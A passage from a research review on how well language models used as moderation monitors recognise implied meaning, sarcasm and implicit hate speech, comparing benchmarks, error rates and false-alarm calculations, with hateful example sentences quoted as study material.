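Part of this gap probably comes from measuring the models differently. For open models such as Qwen, the researchers could read exact probabilities, so they could detect even a slight drop. For GPT-5.4, they had to ask ten times and count the answers. A small drop may not show up in ten answers, and no drop is possible if all ten were "false" to begin with.

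GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised 22 implicatures and lowered its estimate for 17 of them after the follow-up. Qwen did so for 20 of the 21 it recognised, and people for 36 of the 39 they recognised. The models usually respond to a retraction when they have recognised the implicature, so their low scores for belief update come mainly from not recognising it.

Language models do not always respond to a follow-up that cancels an implicature, even when it is blunt. On real conversations, follow-ups that denied the implicature outright, along the lines of "I'm not saying that you could help", raised the cancellation score of GPT-5.4 Thinking only to 0.50.

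### Judging a remark and producing one

A monitor judges text that someone else wrote, but people may decide whether to trust a model as a monitor by how tactfully it writes. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether models that are good at judging responses are also good at producing them. They compared 14 models as "listeners", which judge whether a given response is appropriate, and as "speakers", which must produce an appropriate one.

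They used three tasks. The first concerns presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. A model acting as the speaker should reject that false assumption in its answer, while a model acting as the listener has to judge whether someone else's answer accepted or rejected it. They tested only three models on this task. On one set of political questions, GPT-4o judged 63% of the answers correctly but rejected the false assumption in only 38% of its own answers.

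In the second task, a speaker's choice of a small word signals what they assume. "A sun" is odd because it suggests that there may be several. Each model acts both as a speaker, choosing the word, and as a listener, judging whether a finished sentence is appropriate. Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners. Qwen 3 14B judged 98% of the sentences correctly but picked the right word only 42% of the time. The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better as speakers. They always picked the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly, respectively.

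In the third task, logical deduction, the listener judges whether a conclusion follows from some statements, and the speaker fills in a missing colour so that it does. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3% as a speaker and 51% as a listener, about what it would get by guessing "true" or "false". GPT-5 scored 100% in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a listener, mainly because the researchers could not match its replies to the required format. Replies that software can't read would make a monitor fail as badly as misunderstanding the text would.

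Most models judged better than they produced, which is mildly encouraging for monitoring, but the finding doesn't transfer directly. None of the tasks required working out an unstated claim, and Sieker and Zarrieß caution that the pattern may not extend to implicature. In the first task, they also told the listener what the false assumption was, whereas a monitor usually has to notice the hidden assumption itself.

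DRInQ seems to show the opposite, since Arai and Ren conclude that models are better at inventing situations with an implied meaning than at recovering one. The results probably differ because the studies define success differently. In DRInQ, a writer can succeed in many ways, because many situations can make "Have you done your homework?" sound like a scolding, while a reader has to find the one comment that most people chose. Sieker and Zarrieß's setup was nearly the reverse, with speakers having to find a suitable answer and listeners choosing between two or three labels. Strong or weak writing by a model is therefore poor evidence of how well it will monitor.

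A listener's success also depends on the speaker. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had an AI agent build a block structure from instructions given by other agents, each of which saw only part of the plan. Prompting the builder to consider what the others meant helped when GPT-4.1-mini gave the instructions, but made no clear difference when the newer GPT-5.4-mini did.

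### Reading too much or too little into ordinary remarks

In one DRInQ item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older one asks confidently, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this to mean "I will help you, don't worry," but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Arai and Ren call this error malintent attribution. The model seems to have taken "confidently" as a sign of condescension, whereas people don't usually assume hostility without a clear cue. The model made a related error on an example in which a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks sheepishly, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People understood this as a request to turn the music down. The model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music, which is a possible reading but is supported only by the word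 "sheepishly."

Arai and Ren don't report a false-positive rate for DRInQ, meaning how often models find malice where people find none. Even a low rate would matter, because friendly and neutral messages vastly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages between colleagues are hostile, and a monitor catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest as insults. It would raise 297 false alarms, and only about one flag in five would be correct.

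A natural remedy is to tell the model to be charitable. Arai and Ren tried this. They also tried telling the model not to infer anything from irrelevant details, and leading it through the question, the context and the speaker's intent. This guided reasoning helped the small GPT-5-nano most, raising its accuracy on the full dataset from 41% to 73%. Larger models hardly changed. Because these are overall accuracies, they don't show whether the charitable instruction reduced false accusations or made models miss real insults.

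Other evidence suggests that models judge people's motives too generously. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models and people rated the doctor's possible motives from 1 to 6. When the doctor reported the fraud, four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the wish to harm or humiliate 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did.

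The difference is clearest in free-text answers. In a parallel story about an insurance company, between 8% and 16% of people, depending on the version, said that the employee wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's rate to between 55% and 93%, while adding a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair kept it at 7% or less.

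Wu and Shi also checked whether Gemma detected malice but left it out of its answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property from a model's internal activity, to recognise each motive. For the wish to harm, the internal signal was about as weak as the rating. It rose when the story contained a grudge, so the probe could detect the motive when there was a reason for it. This suggests that asking a monitor to be more candid would not help much. The monitor would need access to the reason for suspicion, which may be in a message from weeks earlier.

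These findings are compatible with the grocery example, since in both cases the models relied heavily on what the text spelled out. They overlooked a motive that some people inferred from general knowledge of human nature, but took one pointed adverb as a sign of contempt. The format may also matter, because DRInQ listed the insult as a possible answer, while Gemma had to come up with a motive itself. A monitor's instructions often name insults, threats and harassment, which may likewise make a hostile reading easier to choose. These studies didn't test that directly.

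It is also unclear whether the people were right about the whistleblower, because a character in a short story has no true motive to check the answers against. The results show only that models and people differ.

Real messages can be just as impossible to resolve when the reader sees only part of the situation. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, asked eight models to explain other people's behaviour in 604 ambiguous everyday episodes. About 30% of the explanations were negative, 18% were positive and the rest were neutral. The models expressed high certainty in only about 5% of them. This isn't evidence of a hostile bias, because there was no human comparison and a negative explanation needn't accuse anyone of malice. However, the models became more certain when the user kept asking without adding facts about the episode. This is more worrying for monitoring,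 because a reviewer who presses a monitor for a clearer verdict may get one just because they asked.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, found less restraint in a smaller study. They asked three models 24 questions, such as whether a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings was cause for concern. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. The standard was strict, since an answer counted as settling the question if its advice made sense only on one interpretation. By a narrower measure, 29 answers settled on a single account of what had happened. One researcher coded the answers, and the models were those available in March 2025.

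Sometimes the models confidently dismissed a suspicion, as when Claude told a student who feared that a teacher had a low opinion of them that they were "probably reading too much into it". The models were also more likely to build on the suggested interpretation when the question was in the first person (36% of answers) than when it described somebody else's situation (19%). A monitor that reads a complaint may therefore lean towards the complainant's interpretation of an ambiguous remark. If it can answer only "harmful" or "harmless", it also cannot report that the remark could be either.

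## Recognising irony and sarcasm

Sarcasm is easier to recognise than most other implied meaning because the literal reading usually clashes with something the reader knows. Current models recognise most of the irony in short stories and tweets. They do worse when the clash depends on local knowledge or an unfamiliar dialect. A model that recognises a sarcastic remark may still misjudge whether it is hostile.

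### The cues a reader uses

A Chinese filmgoer wrote that a ticket was totally worth it because the two-hour film felt like five hours. The comment contains no negative words, but two cues signal sarcasm: the praise for good value clashes with the complaint that the film dragged, and the length is exaggerated. A model trained to detect sarcasm still took the comment as sincere, according to *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026). The same model called some sincere comments sarcastic because they contained quotation marks or a sudden change of emotion.

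Knowing the speaker helps too. "Just what this town needed, another car park" is probably sarcastic coming from someone who has campaigned for cycle lanes for years, but it may be sincere coming from a shopkeeper who petitioned for the car park.

Tone can also signal sarcasm in speech. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that sarcastic speakers tend to slow down, and that listeners can sometimes recognise sarcasm before they hear any word that gives it away. Pitch is less dependable, because some studies of English found that sarcastic speakers lower it and others found that they raise it.

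Plain text removes tone, facial expression and timing. A monitor can still detect exaggeration, and it can detect a clash between the words and the situation if the text or the surrounding thread describes that situation. It can use knowledge of the speaker only if it can see earlier messages. Writers make up for some of the loss with emojis, stretched spellings or tags such as "/s". *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian online discussion, a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm. Benchmarks built only from English text don't test for this.

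Giving a monitor audio as well as text does not necessarily make it better at recognising sarcasm. Chen and colleagues tested two models that accept text and audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on lines from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. When Qwen3-Omni could hear the English lines as well as read them, its FNR fell by about 15 percentage points, but its FPR rose by about 20. Chen and colleagues write in their summary that audio does not improve the detection of real sarcasm, but their detailed results suggest that it made this model more likely to call any line sarcastic.

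The sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm had a higher pitch and more pauses than other sincere lines. But real sarcasm in the sitcoms had a lower pitch than sincere speech, so the models were relying on the wrong cue. To confirm this, the researchers took sincere recordings that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The two Qwen models then labelled between 34% and 61% of the English recordings sarcastic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the same for 5% to 17% of the altered recordings, depending on the language and the type of audio. A voice chat monitor might therefore mistake sincere speech for sarcasm when the speaker has a high voice and pauses a lot.

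### Stories, Reddit comments and tweets

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven general-purpose LLMs with eight smaller models trained for the task. Across six datasets, the smaller models did better overall. GPT-4 was the best of the LLMs and beat the smaller models on some datasets. On tweets from a 2018 irony competition, it had an F1 of 76.5%, against 72.0% for RoBERTa, one of the smaller models. Step-by-step prompting did not help, perhaps because people grasp sarcasm as a whole rather than in stages. *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues) also discusses this idea.

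*Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, by Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, reports a much more favourable result. They wrote two versions of each of 56 short stories that end with a remark, changing only enough to make the remark sincere in one version and sarcastic in the other. Often the change is a single word, such as "quickly" in place of "slowly". GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions about sarcasm correctly, OpenAI's o3 answered 93% and people answered 92%. The difference between o3 and people is about four questions out of 224, and the human participants were few and not native speakers, so the study can't show that o3 understands sarcasm better than people do.

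Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, used harder material, the political comments in the Reddit corpus of Khodak and colleagues. Half of the test comments originally carried the sarcasm tag "/s", which the researchers removed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, with no extra training, judged 70% of the comments correctly, compared with 83% for people.

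Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don’t you get it?!* (2026) describes the 70% as the share of sarcastic comments that the model identified. It is actually the model's accuracy on all comments, and the two kinds of error were very unequal. When half the items are sarcastic, the error rates follow from accuracy and F1:

recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) = 0.748 × 0.299 / 0.252 ≈ 0.89

FPR = recall − (2 × accuracy − 1) = 0.887 − 0.402 ≈ 0.49

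GPT-4 therefore caught 89% of the sarcastic comments, but it also called about half of the sincere ones sarcastic.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because people chose the sarcastic comment from a pair, while GPT-4 judged each comment separately. People chose correctly in 83% of pairs, which is in effect an AUC of 0.83. If GPT-4's underlying scores for sarcastic and sincere comments followed two bell curves of equal width, a common but rough assumption, its error rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.81. On that assumption, GPT-4 could tell the comments apart almost as well as people could, but its threshold for calling a comment sarcastic was far too low.

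Gole and Miranskyy then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on other comments from the same corpus. Its accuracy rose to 83.5%. By the same calculation, it missed about 17% of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sincere ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning how Reddit users write when being sarcastic. Khodak and colleagues had reached 77% accuracy with a classifier that only counts pairs of neighbouring words, so wording alone predicts the tag fairly well.

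Some of the trained model's remaining errors came from missing knowledge. One user replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to a post saying that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, and the model took the reply as sincere. The joke probably depends on knowing that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*.

Training also made the models worse at handling other requests, according to the university. Miranskyy suggests running a trained detector alongside a general model to warn it about sarcastic messages. But sarcasm is much rarer in ordinary comments than in a test where half the items are sarcastic. If 2% of 10,000 comments were sarcastic, roughly the share that Khodak and colleagues found by hand, a detector with the error rates above would catch 166 of the 200 sarcastic comments and raise almost 1,600 false warnings. About one warning in ten would be right.

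Updates to a model can change its performance sharply. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 judged 59% of the Reddit comments correctly. The June version labelled almost every comment as not sarcastic and caught only about one sarcastic comment in a thousand. An operator who switched versions without retesting might not have noticed the drop.

Newer models do well on real tweets. *Sentiment Analysis Benchmark Testing* (Arslan, 2026) tested ten models on 200 tweets from TweetEval, a public dataset that takes its irony examples from the same 2018 competition. F1 ranged from 82% for Minimax M2.7 to 91% for four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If half the tweets were ironic, a model that called all of them ironic would score 67%.

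These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the labels have been public for years and could be in their training data. Arslan's example of an ironic tweet contains the hashtag "#not", which marks it as ironic. If many of the test tweets kept such tags, the models had an easier task than a monitor usually has.

| Material | Model | Model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories written for the test (accuracy) | GPT-4 | 85% | 92% |
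| | o3 | 93% | 92% |
| Political Reddit comments (accuracy) | GPT-4 | 70% | 83% |
| | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | 83.5% | 83% |
| Tweets (F1) | Ten models from 2026 | 82–91% | not tested |

Much of the difference comes from the material. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher on the stories than on the Reddit comments, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. The stories were written to include the event that makes the remark sarcastic, whereas understanding a Reddit comment may require knowing about last week's debate or an actor's old roles. The Reddit test is also harder than ordinary sarcasm in one respect, because commenters mostly add "/s" to remarks they expect to be misunderstood.

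### Near-perfect scores on synthetic sarcasm

Many researchers now test models on sarcastic text written by a language model. *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* (Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh, 2026) found that models with near-perfect accuracy on this synthetic sarcasm did no better than random guessing on natural human speech.

Generated sarcasm can be very obvious. In an example from *Sarc7*, someone asks whether a presentation is finished, and the generated answer is "I only stayed up until 3 AM because sleep is just so overrated". A reader can recognise the sarcasm without knowing anything about the speaker or the occasion. The reply about becoming an atheist lacks this exaggeration.

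Mahato and colleagues attribute the high scores to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. For example, if every sarcastic line in a dataset began with "Oh" and no other line did, a model could get full marks by looking for that word.

The shortcut in this case is harder to see, because it lies in how predictable the text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so the text they write is often more predictable than human writing. Entropy measures this unpredictability. If p is the probability of each possible next word, the entropy is:

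H = −Σ p log₂ p

When only two next words are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. When one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the sarcastic lines in a synthetic dataset differ from the sincere ones in their pattern of entropy, a model can separate them without working out what anyone meant. Natural speech lacks this pattern, so this method doesn't work on it.

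To support this explanation, Mahato and colleagues examined the geometry of the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model), analysed entropy, and ran causal interventions, in which researchers change one factor and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. The interventions are important because the other two methods could show that entropy and the models' answers are correlated without showing that one causes the other. Mahato and colleagues conclude that the models recognise statistical traces of generated text and are "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on.

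Some models do beat chance on human writing. GPT-4 did so on the Reddit comments without training on the task, and the ten models in Arslan's test did much better than chance on tweets written by people. The evidence from hidden states also does not directly cover the strongest models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders access to the internals of their leading models. Even so, a company that tests its monitor only on generated sarcasm could badly overestimate how well the monitor will work on real posts.

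### Dialects and mixed languages

"The sun is out and I am at work yay" is an obvious complaint to people who treat sunshine as a rare pleasure. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) point out in *Nek Minit* that speakers of Indian English may not take it as sarcastic. They tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 150 sarcastic texts from each of three varieties of English. The table shows the share of these texts that each model recognised as sarcastic.

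| | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain prompt | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemma, with web search | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Gemma, guided prompt | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama, plain prompt | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama, guided prompt | 90% | 92% | 79% |

The guided prompt asks the model to consider the context and the writer's real attitude, make a first judgement, and then check it. It helped a lot, but every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%. The results don't show how many sincere texts the guided prompt would make the models misread.

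Gemma failed in different ways on the two less familiar varieties. With the plain prompt, it failed on 61 of the Indian texts, but 43 of those failures were requests for more context. It failed on 45 of the Australian texts and labelled 36 of them sincere. A request for context is a much better failure for a monitor, because someone can supply what is missing. Web search reduced these requests on Indian texts from 43 to 4, but Gemma still labelled 18 texts sincere, presumably because it doesn't search when it hasn't detected a problem.

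Part of the gap between varieties may again come from the test material. Crowd workers wrote the American sentences for a dataset, with help from GPT-3, while the Australian and Indian texts are real reviews and online comments from the BESSTIE collection. A fair test of dialect would use natural texts for all three varieties.

Dialect can also cause false alarms. *'Are you joking, mate?'*, an article in Pearls and Irritations by one of the BESSTIE researchers, reports that language models are more likely to classify a text as hateful if it is in African-American English. A monitor could therefore mistake a local way of speaking for hostility, as well as missing local forms of sarcasm.

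Many people mix languages within a sentence, which causes similar problems. On Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the small model DistilBERT reached 84% accuracy after researchers trained it for the task, partly on a small amount of generated text. It beat Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which received only instructions and, in some tests, a few examples. None of these four is among the strongest current models, which might well beat DistilBERT. But a platform with many Hinglish users may gain more from training a small model on Hinglish than from choosing a somewhat larger general model.

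### Sarcastic threats and harmless jokes

Suppose a woman changes the locks on her flat and receives the message "I'm sure those new locks will keep you perfectly safe."

If the message comes from a former partner who has broken in twice, it is a threat. A monitor may recognise the sarcasm and still let the message through, because it treats sarcasm as a sign that the writer is joking. Nobody warns the woman or checks on her. If the message comes from her brother, who has just watched her lock herself out, the same sarcasm is a harmless joke. A monitor that treats sarcasm as a sign of hostility would flag it and might get the brother's account suspended. To tell the threat from the joke, a monitor has to know what happened before the message, because both are sarcastic.

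Models are better at recognising irony than at judging harm. The ten models in Arslan's test scored between 82% and 91% on irony, but between 65% and 82% on hatefulness and no higher than 75% on offensiveness. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks use different tweets and somewhat different measures.

Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, tested how irony affects moderation by writing 300 statements in several versions, including a formal one and an ironic one that pretends to approve of the view it mocks. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek v4 and Kimi-K3, labelled each statement as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. The share of wrong labels rose from 10.9% for the formal versions to 23.5% for the ironic ones, and most of the wrong labels were too mild.

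Error rates differed widely between models. Kimi-K3 was wrong about 2.7% of the time on both versions, while the other four models were wrong on 20% to 42% of the ironic ones. It is also unclear how many of these answers were actually wrong. The research team set the reference labels, with AI help in the first round. Zhou found that these labels matched the majority vote of three outside readers on only 53% of 34 ironic statements. On the same statements, the models' error rate was 28% by the team's labels but 52% by the readers' vote. The error rate rose with irony by a similar amount under either standard, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

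A short instruction to judge what the writer meant, not the literal words, reduced the error rate on the ironic statements from 28.8% to 19.2% in the four models given it. A general request to be careful reduced it by only about two percentage points. Having a model rewrite each statement in formal language before labelling it raised the error rate by 22 points, probably because the rewriting removed or changed the cues the irony depended on. A monitor that summarises or translates posts before judging them could have the same problem.

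The same four models that labelled harmful irony too mildly also flagged harmless irony as harmful. Zhou tested them on 80 harmless ironic statements, and even when "benign" was a possible answer, they chose a harmful label in 60% of their responses. With the instruction about the writer's real meaning, the figure was almost the same, at 63%. The sample is small, and Zhou and the models wrote the statements together, so natural posts might give different figures.

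*SarcasTraps* (2026) found that, in Turkish, small models trained to detect hate speech often missed it when it was sarcastic, while LLMs tended to flag non-hateful sarcasm as hateful. Combining the two would not necessarily cancel out their errors. In a chain like DoorDash's, the small model could wrongly clear hateful sarcasm before it reached the LLM, and the LLM could then flag harmless jokes among the remaining messages.

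Prompts that help a model detect sarcasm can also increase false alarms. *Sarc7* compared two prompts on lines from television series, using models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the second asked the model to compare the emotion of a remark with the emotion of the situation. Claude correctly identified 10% of polite sarcasm with the first prompt and 33% with the second. But the share of non-sarcastic lines that it recognised as such fell from 91% to 66%.

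In one of the non-sarcastic exchanges, a character catches a friend in a small lie and teases him with "Like you, you big liar!" All five models tested, from 2024 and 2025, called this obnoxious sarcasm. The emotion prompt led the model to read disgust into the word "liar", although the friends were only playing.

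## Hostile claims made without hostile words

Implicit hate speech demeans a group without slurs or openly hostile words. It is sometimes sarcastic, but often the writer means every word literally, so there is no mismatch between what the writer says and means to reveal the hostility. Language models miss far more of it than of open abuse. Background knowledge helps them catch it, but there is little evidence that such knowledge also stops them from flagging harmless texts.

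### How an ordinary sentence can demean a group

"Even the women on the team understood the budget" sounds like praise, but "even" presupposes that the women were the least likely to understand it. A colleague who objects "No, they didn't" makes the insult worse, because denying a sentence normally leaves its presuppositions in place. The comparison in "She's very good at maths for a girl" similarly praises one girl by assuming a low standard for all the others.

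*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) discusses two texts that its detection system missed. One is a rhetorical question: "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?" It implies that women have nothing left to complain about. The other is phrased as an observation that most of the people who serve snacks and clean up at the cinema are Asian, but it draws on a stereotype about which jobs Asian people do. A campaigner for better pay at cinemas could make the same observation with the opposite intention.

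A classifier that relies on words learns which ones tend to appear in hateful training examples. "Women", "vote" and "fighting" appear in plenty of harmless texts, so they are weak evidence of hate. If many of the hateful examples mention Muslims, the classifier may also wrongly treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of hate.

Training a larger model on labelled examples doesn't necessarily solve this. *ParsHate* (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 to detect hate in a dataset of Persian texts. Both reached an F1 of 84% on explicit hate, but only 3% and 6% on implicit hate. Implicit texts made up 7% of the hateful texts but 31% of the ones the trained Llama model missed, so the model was about six times as likely to miss an implicitly hateful text as an explicitly hateful one. Implicit texts made up 22% of GPT-5's misses, so it was nearly four times as likely to miss them.

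A classifier may also learn patterns that apply only to the dataset it was trained on. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), the small model BERT scored 78% on tweets from Latent Hatred after training on other tweets from that collection. It scored 57% on the Social Bias Frames posts and 53% on a third dataset. Adding annotators' statements of what posts implied to the training raised the scores on those other two datasets to 61% and 59%.

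### Flagging a text and writing out what it implies

Researchers test models on two tasks. In the first, the model labels a text as hateful or not, and researchers measure its accuracy or F1. In the second, the model writes out the text's implied statement, and researchers compare it with one that an annotator wrote.

*HateMirage* (2026) splits the second task into the target, intent and implication of a comment, and scores each with two measures. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The other measure is the similarity between the lists of numbers that a model called Sentence-BERT produces for the two texts.

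Suppose the annotator wrote "women are bad at driving". A model that answers "women are good at driving" makes the opposite claim but gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, because four of the five words match in the same order. A correct paraphrase such as "female motorists lack skill" gets 0 because it shares no words with the annotator's answer. Sentence-BERT handles the paraphrase better, but it can also rate opposite claims as similar because they are about the same subject.

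The second task matters because a model can flag the right text for the wrong reason. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Italy, where Elena Cecchettin spoke publicly after her sister was murdered by an ex-boyfriend. A Facebook user commented that silence was dignified and that Cecchettin was making a spectacle of the tragedy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the comment implied that women "are exploited to attract audiences and attention". When the researchers supplied facts about the murder from Wikipedia, the model wrote that the comment implied that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified. The first answer makes the comment sound almost like a defence of women, but either answer could accompany the correct label, "misogynistic".

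Other explanations are too vague to be wrong. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on training models to explain their labels, includes one that says only that a post disparages people because of their race through "coded or indirect language". That would fit almost any implicitly racist post, and it doesn't show whether the model knew what the code meant.

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores a model's explanations separately from its labels. It checks whether an explanation states a conclusion, names a protected group, and quotes words that affected the model's decision. When the model calls a text hateful, *HateXScore* tests the quotation by masking the quoted words and measuring how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. A fourth check is whether these parts fit together. The final score is the average of the four and runs from 0 to 1.

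The accuracy of a model's labels often did not match the quality of its explanations. Mistral 7B correctly labelled 85% of the texts in HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, but scored only 0.16 for its quotations. GPT-4o's explanations scored 0.83 on both Latent Hatred and another dataset, HASOC, but its labels were correct 72% of the time on Latent Hatred and 56% on HASOC.

This score doesn't show that a model understood the implication either. In its explanation, a model could quote the question about voting rights, name women as the target and still get the implied claim wrong. The checks also conflict when the model calls a text harmless, because naming a group then raises one part of the score and lowers another.

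When a model disagreed with a dataset's label and its explanation scored above 0.5, human experts sided with the model 75% of the time. Some of these labels are doubtful. For example, Latent Hatred labels the post "hate white people" as not hateful. But the experts read the model's explanation before deciding, and a well-written explanation may have persuaded them.

### Supplying the missing background

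If a model misses an implication because it lacks a fact, an obvious remedy is to supply the fact. Earlier systems tried this by looking up the names in a post, often with poor results. For a tweet about Donald Trump seeking visas for foreign workers, one retrieved the definition of a trump card.

Brook and Markov instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the whole post and write a short paragraph of background. They prompted it for relevant facts and any implicit meaning or sarcasm, without mentioning hate speech. They then converted the post and the paragraph into separate lists of numbers, joined the lists and passed them to a small classifier they had trained on labelled examples. They also tried three other ways of combining post and background, but all three did worse on the main task, separating hateful posts from harmless ones.

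They tested the method on the 21,480 tweets in Latent Hatred and on 10,995 memes, half of them misogynistic. F1 here is the average of the scores for hateful and harmless items.

| | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: type of implicit hate | Memes: misogynistic or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, no background | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Small classifier with background | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
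| Gemini labels the item directly | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

On tweets, the classifier with background beat Gemini by five points, but only three of those points came from the background. The other two came from the small classifier being trained on thousands of labelled tweets from the same collection, while Gemini was given none. On memes, asking Gemini directly worked slightly better and required no training. The method still requires running a large model, because Gemini has to write a paragraph for every post.

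Background also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without background, and it flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously passed. One of the harmless tweets warned people that becoming a "groyper" would ruin their lives. Gemini correctly explained that groypers are a white nationalist movement, and the classifier apparently took the hostile ideas in the explanation as a sign that the tweet was hostile. Some of the missed tweets were openly violent, such as "yes kill all christians". The long, neutral background paragraph may have made the threat less prominent.

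Crescenzi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B other kinds of information alongside 1,120 implicitly misogynistic Italian Facebook comments. With an English prompt, the model recognised 77% of them from the comment alone and 89% when it also saw the headline of the news article the comment was posted under. With an Italian prompt and passages from two feminist books, it recognised 92%. On English posts, many of them cruder jokes, passages from the same books lowered the share from 97% to 72%, and irrelevant passages may have distracted the model.

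Gajewska and colleagues had one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash act as a moderator and consult a second copy when it was unsure. The second copy received Wikipedia material about the group mentioned in the text, such as the history of segregation for a post that longs for the old American South. They tested this on 600 short texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset about various groups. Gemini caught 42% of the hateful texts with a plain prompt and 75% with the consultation.

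### Sorting texts by what the reader has to know

Not every text needs background. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, describe a framework called FAID that first sorts comments into three classes and then handles each class differently:

- Shallow: the meaning is on the surface, as in "He only got the job because he is black." A small BERT model decides.
- Targeted: the reader has to work out who or what the comment refers to, as in "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." An LLM writes an explanation, and a small model reads it with the comment.
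- Context-dependent: the meaning depends on a missing situation, as in "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." An LLM infers the situation, following a set of written rules that other LLM agents revised during training.

The classes include harmless comments as well as hateful ones. The table shows the share that FAID labelled correctly, with GPT-4 alone for comparison.

| | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent | All | GPT-4, all |
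|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 82% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 75% |
| Latent Hatred | 64% | 81% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 79% | 75% | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% | 83% |

Shallow comments were not always the easiest to classify, and on Latent Hatred they were the hardest. This is partly because FAID handles them with its weakest model. When the researchers instead gave shallow comments to the LLM method used for context-dependent ones, accuracy on Latent Hatred rose from 64% to 71%, but each comment took seconds instead of a few hundredths of a second.

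The high score for targeted comments should also be read with some caution, because FAID trains that part of the system on the test comments themselves, without their labels. A live monitor can't do this for a post that has just arrived.

Accuracy also hides which errors a system makes. On State_ToxiCN, FAID was about as accurate as DuPL, a rival method in which LLMs argue about the possibly hateful parts of a comment. But FAID's F1 was 73% and DuPL's was 81%. Accuracy and F1 together give the share of all comments that a system correctly flags:

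correct flags = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

This comes to about 34 in every 100 comments for FAID and 55 for DuPL. Since the two made nearly the same number of errors in total, DuPL must also have wrongly flagged about 21 more harmless comments in every 100. A platform that compared only their accuracy would miss both differences.

### Harmless texts that models flag

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use the term "excessive sensitivity" for a model's flagging of harmless texts because they mention certain groups or topics. They illustrate it with a local news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime against black women and expresses no hostility towards them.

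They tested three models on sets of texts that were half hateful and half harmless, after removing any that contained profanity. With equal halves, the false-positive rate follows from the published precision and recall:

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The results below are for a prompt that asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.

| Share of harmless texts flagged | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
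|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% | 23% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 26% | 6% |
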